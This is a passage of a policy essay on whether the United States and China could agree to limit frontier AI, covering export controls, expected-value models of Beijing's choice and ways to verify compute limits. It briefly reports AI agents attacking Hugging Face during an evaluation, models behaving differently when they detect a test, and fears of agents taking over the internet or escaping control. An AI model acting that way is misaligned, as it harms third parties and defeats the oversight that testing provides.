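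OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is closer to a ceiling. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The effect on China would depend on how often the limit rose. If it started at 110 and rose by 10 points every two years, the follower in the example would catch up after four years. If it rose by 10 points a year, the leader would never have to wait and the gap would stay at 20. Chinese negotiators would therefore care a lot about who decided when to raise it. If an American company could raise the limit for everyone by proving that its own model was safe, China might never have time to catch up.

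### The link to export controls

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American policy institute, told the Associated Press that export controls make it unclear to Beijing what Washington means by cooperation. If Washington wants China's help with frontier AI safety while restricting Chinese access to computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Xiang Ligang, another Chinese telecoms analyst, called Amodei's position contradictory because he seeks China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. The two aims can coexist, since Washington negotiated arms limits with Moscow for decades while restricting Soviet access to Western technology. But the Soviet Union had built a nuclear arsenal as large as America's by the time it signed the main agreements, whereas China is far behind the United States in computing power.

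Washington could offer a ceiling and leave its export controls alone, or relax some of them as China accepted restrictions on its largest data centres. Americans reasonably worry that, under the second offer, Beijing could abandon the agreement once Chinese companies had the chips and build faster than before. Selling the chips in stages would reduce that risk, but it would also let Washington keep putting pressure on Beijing, which Chinese officials would dislike.

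Chinese officials haven't said that they would accept a limit on AI development if Washington lifted its chip export controls, so Beijing can't treat the controls as the only obstacle to one. Amodei hasn't made it easy to find out whether they would, because in December he still listed the controls among the ways to slow AI worldwide (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

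### The right to develop

Chinese officials say that every country has an equal right to develop AI. In June 2026 Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) summarises a speech Xi gave in Shanghai that month on building a "just and equitable" system for governing AI. Li's *Hong Kong can serve as a 'launch pad' for AI firms* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to become a key driver of shared prosperity for all countries.

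This is a strong argument against a freeze, which would forbid China to build what America already has, but a weak one against a ceiling that applies to everyone. The right to develop AI also has to be weighed against other people's right not to suffer from its accidents. If a Chinese or American model shut down a hospital network in Kenya, equality between Beijing and Washington would do little to help the patients.

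For most countries, developing AI means using it in schools, farms and clinics, which they can do with existing models. Beijing can reply that access to other people's models can end suddenly. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, as Chhabra told the Senate. The commerce ministry complained about geographical restrictions like these in its September statement.

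China doesn't apply the principle consistently. It accepted a privileged position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Beijing seems to object mainly to rules that would put China among the countries without the technology.

### AI as a replacement for property

Chinese officials also have an economic reason to resist a slowdown, although they didn't mention it in the replies described above. For two decades, building and selling homes drove much of China's growth. At their peak, property and the industries that depend on it made up about a quarter of the economy. In 2020 the government restricted how much developers could borrow, and the boom ended the following year. According to official figures, investment in property fell from 14.8 trillion yuan in 2021 to 10 trillion in 2024, and local governments'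 income from selling land fell from 8.7 trillion yuan to 4.9 trillion.

Beijing is looking to advanced technology for new growth. The current five-year plan makes the use of AI one of its main strategies, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after working for years to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told *Fortune* that Xi sees AI as "the new internet", a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power.

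The AI industry is much too small to replace property by itself. Its sales were about 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the government research institute CAICT. Sales would have to grow more than fivefold to match the 4.8 trillion yuan of annual investment that property had lost, although sales and investment aren't strictly comparable. AI also creates few jobs for laid-off construction workers, and it gives local governments no land to sell.

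AI could contribute much more by making other industries more productive. If it added half a percentage point to growth every year for a decade, the economy would end up about 5 percent larger than otherwise, a gain of roughly 7 trillion yuan a year at the economy's present size. A freeze would put some of that gain at risk, though not the part that comes from spreading existing models through the economy. If existing models could deliver 60 percent of the gain, a freeze would cost China about 3 trillion yuan a year by the end of the decade, around 2 percent of output. That is a serious cost, but Beijing also chose to crack down on internet companies and restrict property developers, and those policies were expensive too.

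How much China would give up by slowing down depends on whether future models would bring mostly small improvements or entirely new industries. Nobody knows which, and officials who hope for new industries will want to keep developing them.

### Managing the risks while building

Guo told reporters that China gives development and security equal weight. Ma told the *Global Times* that China was advancing AI and its regulation in parallel. Gong offered civil aviation as a model, because strict safety rules haven't stopped engineers from improving aircraft. Gong also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents.

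Aviation has stronger rules than this comparison suggests. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until regulators have certified the design, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type that proves dangerous. In March 2019, China's regulator became the first national regulator to ground the Boeing 737 Max, after two of the aircraft had crashed within five months. The American regulator followed two days later. A similar system for AI would let officials hold a model back for as long as it took to fix, even if its maker lost billions.

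AI can also do harm earlier in its development than an airliner can. A faulty airliner is mostly harmless until it flies, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A regulator that certified only finished products would have acted too late to prevent the attack. It would have had to supervise training and testing, which Chinese rules on chatbots largely do not cover.

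Engineers also know a lot about why aircraft fail. They can test a wing until it breaks and calculate the stress it will meet in service. Nobody can yet test a model's goals this reliably, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. This is why Amodei wants more time, and Xue's warning in Hong Kong supports him. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Guardian* that neither government seemed prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

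Developing AI while managing its risks can still work if the dangers grow slowly enough for people to learn from each failure how to prevent a worse one. China's regulators have mostly worked this way, adding rules as new products appeared. The approach would fail if the first serious accident were irreversible, and the two governments have no agreed estimate of how likely that is.

### When Beijing would gain from a limit

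A simple calculation can show how much the decision depends on that estimate. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a limit, and q the smaller chance with one. A is what AI is worth to Beijing without a limit if no catastrophe happens, and B is what it is worth with one. L is the loss from a catastrophe. On average, Beijing does better by accepting the limit if:

(1 − q)B − qL > (1 − p)A − pL

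Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 to Beijing without a limit on AI and 80 with one, and a bad outcome is worth −400 either way. If the chance of a bad outcome is 1 percent with the limit, the limit is worth 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 400, or 75.2. If the chance is 5 percent without the limit, having no limit is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400, or 75, so Beijing should narrowly accept. If the chance without the limit is 2 percent, having no limit is worth 90, and Beijing should refuse.

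Two Chinese leaders could therefore agree about everything except p and reach opposite decisions. The decision changes at a p of just under 5 percent. The table shows how this threshold moves when one of the other numbers changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Beijing accepts if p is above | What could cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | |
| B rises from 80 to 90 | 3.0% | A ceiling instead of a freeze, or access to American chips |
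| B falls from 80 to 70 | 6.9% | A freeze that leaves China further behind, or tighter export controls |
| A falls from 100 to 84 | 1.8% | The American lead grows, so China expects less from an open race |
| L rises from 400 to 900 | 3.0% | Leaders decide that a catastrophe could threaten the Party's rule |
| q rises from 1% to 3% | 6.9% | Beijing expects American companies to cheat |

Beijing's estimate of p would probably rise most after an accident in China, particularly one involving a Chinese model. Test results could also raise it if Chinese laboratories found the same dangerous behaviour that American ones report. Warnings from Anthropic would probably raise it much less, because Chinese officials have an obvious reason to discount them.

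B could even be higher than A, since Beijing might prefer a ceiling that gave China equality with the United States to an open race it expected to lose. Beijing should then accept the ceiling however small p was, provided it didn't make a catastrophe more likely. A leadership that considered Amodei's fears absurd could still sign such an agreement to catch up.

The same ceiling would be less attractive to Washington. If an open race is worth 120 to the United States because it expects to win, and the other numbers stay the same, Washington should refuse the ceiling unless p is above 8.6 percent. If both governments put p between 5 and 8.6 percent, Beijing would accept the ceiling and Washington would refuse it.

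These numbers are only illustrations, and no government decides by putting numbers like these into a formula. Leaders may also care more about avoiding humiliation than about average outcomes, which would make Beijing slower to accept any plan from an American company. Each government controls q only partly. If China stopped at the ceiling while an American laboratory secretly went past it, Beijing would have given up some of AI's value and still face much of the danger.

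## Whether an agreement with China could be checked and would hold

Even if Beijing wanted a limit on AI, Washington would agree to one only if it expected China to keep it. Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington should not expect this. McGuire led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing.

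### The sceptics' case

McGuire makes three claims:

1. China won't accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up and doesn't fear American reprisals.
2. Nobody could verify an agreement if China did accept one.
3. China would probably break it.

As evidence of Beijing's priorities, he cites the Geneva talks of 2024, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also notes that Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. China has never been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance in arms control before that crisis, but about nine months after it they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

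McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's incentives:

1. Loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its word.
2. Tighten the controls as far as possible, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
3. Leave policy alone and wait for an AI crisis that frightens Beijing into cooperating.

He prefers to tighten the controls, which he calls "maximum pressure", while holding talks only on safety. He argues that if China were far behind and falling further, it would want a deal even if it constrained American AI only modestly, and would keep to it for fear that Washington would use its superior models to catch any cheating.

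That fits badly with his claim that nobody could verify an agreement. If better AI could expose Chinese cheating, verification depends on the tools available and how much cheating they would miss.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he said the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International reported that he still thought a global pause very unlikely, and doubted above all that it would last, but said governments should try for one anyway.

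### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and they use a lot of electricity. Most verification proposals therefore start with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and examines where each kind of check would stop working.

The first step is to count chips as they leave the factory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to a known data centre. Huawei's chips come from factories in China, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into those too. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today,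 because it would be too large and complex.

Next, inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

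Satellites can then find the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings that small. One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help too, if power companies cooperate. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit.

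Once inside, inspectors could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, isn't feasible yet.

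Some of these tools may be available soon because Washington wants them for its export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and what for. They think officials could introduce all of these within about a year. Their approach would rely heavily on exporters and private auditors because the American export control agency is short of staff. They add that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

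Beijing would have to consent to much of this. It has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the secrets in a frontier data centre are far more valuable than those in most chemical plants.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, the American institute that favours a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which other countries could join later.

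The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum.

Under the treaty, governments would move AI chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Clusters of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would be allowed only at these sites. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

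People could keep using existing models, but Chinese companies could not train a rival to the best American ones, so for China the draft would work much like a freeze. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say that America would be giving up its technological lead. China would have an equal place on the council, and American companies could no longer use their huge data centres to pull further ahead.

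They admit that neither government has the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also acknowledge that a country could expel the inspectors and quickly start a large training run, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

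### What inspectors would miss

How much cheating inspectors would miss depends heavily on where the limit is set. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the draft's maximum and 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The times are calculated for chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

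| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing unusual, fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site | 7 hours | 10 months |

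If the training limit were 10^24 FLOP, a site that looks like a hospital from above could be used to exceed it in a month, which is why the draft restricts clusters of more than 16 chips. If the limit were 10^27, a cheat would need about 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide that many in one place, though they can't rule it out, and a government might also link several smaller sites. A high limit, which Beijing is more likely to accept, would be much easier to check than a low one, but it would also allow more dangerous models.

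Better algorithms would gradually weaken either limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years developers could match a 10^27 model with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and the hidden site with 10,000 chips would need three and a half months instead of eight years. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling or restrict research.

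Research is the hardest activity to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

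Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce research limits and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most useful for finding secret projects. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a large project would have to recruit from a small group. American regulators already give people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and a treaty could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, where informants risk far harsher punishment and have no free press to turn to. It would become less effective everywhere as AI systems took over more of the research, because fewer people would know about a secret project.

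Stealing a model avoids most of these checks. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't have to train it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it would. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a determined government. Under a freeze, China could close much of the gap by stealing the best American model, so Washington would have to rely on security at American companies as well as on inspections in China.

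### Checking chips without trusting them

Even at a declared site, the two governments would have to agree on the measuring equipment. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American lawmakers proposed adding location tracking to exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. Beijing is unlikely to trust American chips to report on Chinese data centres, and Washington is equally unlikely to trust Chinese chips to do so.

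*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine learning conference, describes a method for recording fingerprints, short codes calculated from data, of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints show what data moved, but inspectors would still need other methods to work out whether the computation was allowed.

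One such method is to rerun part of the work. A company says what its chips were doing, and inspectors pick some stretches at random, repeat the computation and compare the results with the record. They don't have to repeat very much. If 5 percent of the record is false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

But this only works on chips that the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first on hidden capacity. They leave open how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement and respond to a violation.

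### How good the checks have to be

McGuire is right that nobody could guarantee to catch all cheating, but arms control has usually relied on a lower standard. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. By that standard, a hidden container of 100 chips may not matter much if the ceiling is high, but 100,000 hidden chips would.

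A government's decision to cheat depends on the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught. Let d be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating undetected and P the loss if caught. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

d > G ÷ (G + P)

If the loss equals the gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 percent. If the loss is four times the gain, a chance above 20 percent is enough. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the chance has to exceed 80 percent.

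The obvious penalty for cheating is that the other side starts building again, and the United States could restart with much more computing power than China. Beijing would therefore lose more than Washington if caught cheating, and China would need a more reliable way to verify American compliance than the United States would need to verify China's. McGuire's argument covers only the American side.

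By the same formula, sceptics are right to refuse a deal when G is too large relative to P. If secretly building the first superintelligence would give a country lasting dominance, G might be 99 times P. Detection would then have to be more than 99 percent likely, and no one can guarantee that with current methods.

### Pressure or concession

American experts are also split over whether tighter export controls would make Beijing more willing to negotiate, as the news site Domino Theory reported in May 2026. Besides McGuire, supporters of tighter controls include Anthropic, which argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Bessent's remark that Washington could hold talks because it was ahead fits their view.

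Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, by contrast, thinks that attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the controls "an act of aggression". He would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, because they haven't stopped China from building powerful AI.

China's complaints about chips at the Geneva talks suggest both that the controls hurt, as McGuire says, and that they crowd out discussion of safety, as his opponents say. The 2026 talks don't show which side is right either, because Beijing returned while most of the controls were still in place, but after Washington had approved limited sales of H200 chips in January.

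The Cold War partly supports each camp. Moscow accepted the hotline and the partial test ban in 1963, when the United States had many more nuclear weapons. It accepted caps on its missiles only in 1972, after a large build-up had brought it close to equality. A wide American lead in AI might therefore be enough to get China to accept notification or a narrow limit, but not a cap on its most important capabilities. One prominent Chinese security executive has already responded to American hacking models by calling for a Chinese equivalent.

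Maximum pressure would also take a long time to work. Even if Chinese AI stopped improving, the American lead would take ten months to grow from eight months to 18. If the controls halved China's speed, it would take 20 months. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, agents could have that ability before the United States gained the extra bargaining power.

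Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that the United States should use pressure, but want that pressure to be negotiable. They think that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore threaten to hold back Chinese AI to win a slowdown that binds both countries. McGuire, by contrast, wants to keep export controls out of the talks. Beijing then couldn't expect to get them lifted in return for restraint, so it would lose one of its main reasons to agree.

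Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. His group, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting organization, wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. But Beijing could prolong the talks while its companies caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months.

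### Talks that need little checking

Some useful agreements would need almost no verification. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, rejects a deal exchanging chips for safety and any grand bargain to end the competition, and instead wants narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Testers could compare how they organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but withhold the prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology. If China ignored what it learned, the United States would have lost very little.

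Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of communicating before an emergency. American and Chinese security experts have jointly warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Officials who already know each other would have a better chance of getting that decision right.

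Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings modelled on the military talks about safety at sea that the two countries set up in 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. If AI talks were also suspended whenever relations worsened, the two governments would lose them when they most needed them.

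McGuire accepts that talks could build relationships for later negotiations, but doubts they would change Beijing's view. He may be right that they wouldn't persuade Beijing to accept a ceiling on AI. But both governments can benefit from cooperating on incidents and testing without either changing its mind about who should lead in AI.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries which drop safety rules to win the AI race gain a lead of only months, while spreading tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons that threaten everyone. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. That overstates how easily leads disappear, because Chinese models still trail by about seven months. But the broader argument doesn't require the lead to disappear. A seven-month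 lead protects Americans poorly if their own models escape control, or if criminals can download a dangerous Chinese model seven months later.

Abiri gives a reason for both countries to want mutual rules, but it is not a reason for either to go first. A country that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, and its rival's models would remain just as dangerous.

### The same test for Washington

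McGuire's three claims could also be made about the United States. Washington may refuse real constraints while it believes it can stay ahead, China may be unable to verify American compliance, and the United States may not keep its promise.

There is good evidence that Washington would refuse. Trump and Mike Johnson have both rejected a pause because they think America would lose its edge over China. Vice-president JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, because China might carry on. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, advises American officials to talk but sign nothing enforceable, since other countries could use American limits to catch up. Sceptics in Washington expect Beijing to reason in much the same way.

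American opinion is mixed. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged officials to discuss the pace of AI development in the September talks. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). An American president who agreed to a limit might therefore find more support among voters than in Congress.

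R Street cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning of where talks can lead. The treaty capped battleships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan. It held for more than a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A cap on AI that gave China a smaller share would probably cause the same resentment.

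In some ways, China could verify American compliance more easily than the United States could verify China's. American companies publish a lot, their employees talk to journalists, and public companies have to tell investors about large projects. But China would also have to rule out secret government programmes and data centres that American companies run in other countries. Amodei says outside evaluators with employee-like access are the key to verifying any slowdown, but his example is METR, an American organisation. Beijing would have little reason to trust its findings, and American security officials would be very reluctant to give Chinese inspectors the same access.

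Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise would last. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. As Abiri recounts, his administration then treated safeguards as a danger to American technological leadership and threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements. Within the same term, Washington approved sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026, then tightened its chip controls again in November. Chinese officials also remember that the United States has left several arms control and climate agreements.

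A formal treaty would be harder to abandon than a presidential promise, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. If Trump made only a political commitment, his successor could drop it in January 2029. Xi faces no competitive election, so a Chinese promise might outlast an American one. But no Chinese court, opposition party or newspaper could expose him if he secretly broke it.

Because of these doubts, each side would want the other to act first. Washington can stop future sales but can't easily take back chips it has already delivered, while either government can quickly abandon a promise to slow down. Beijing would therefore want chips early in any deal, and Washington would want to withhold them until China had shown that it was complying.
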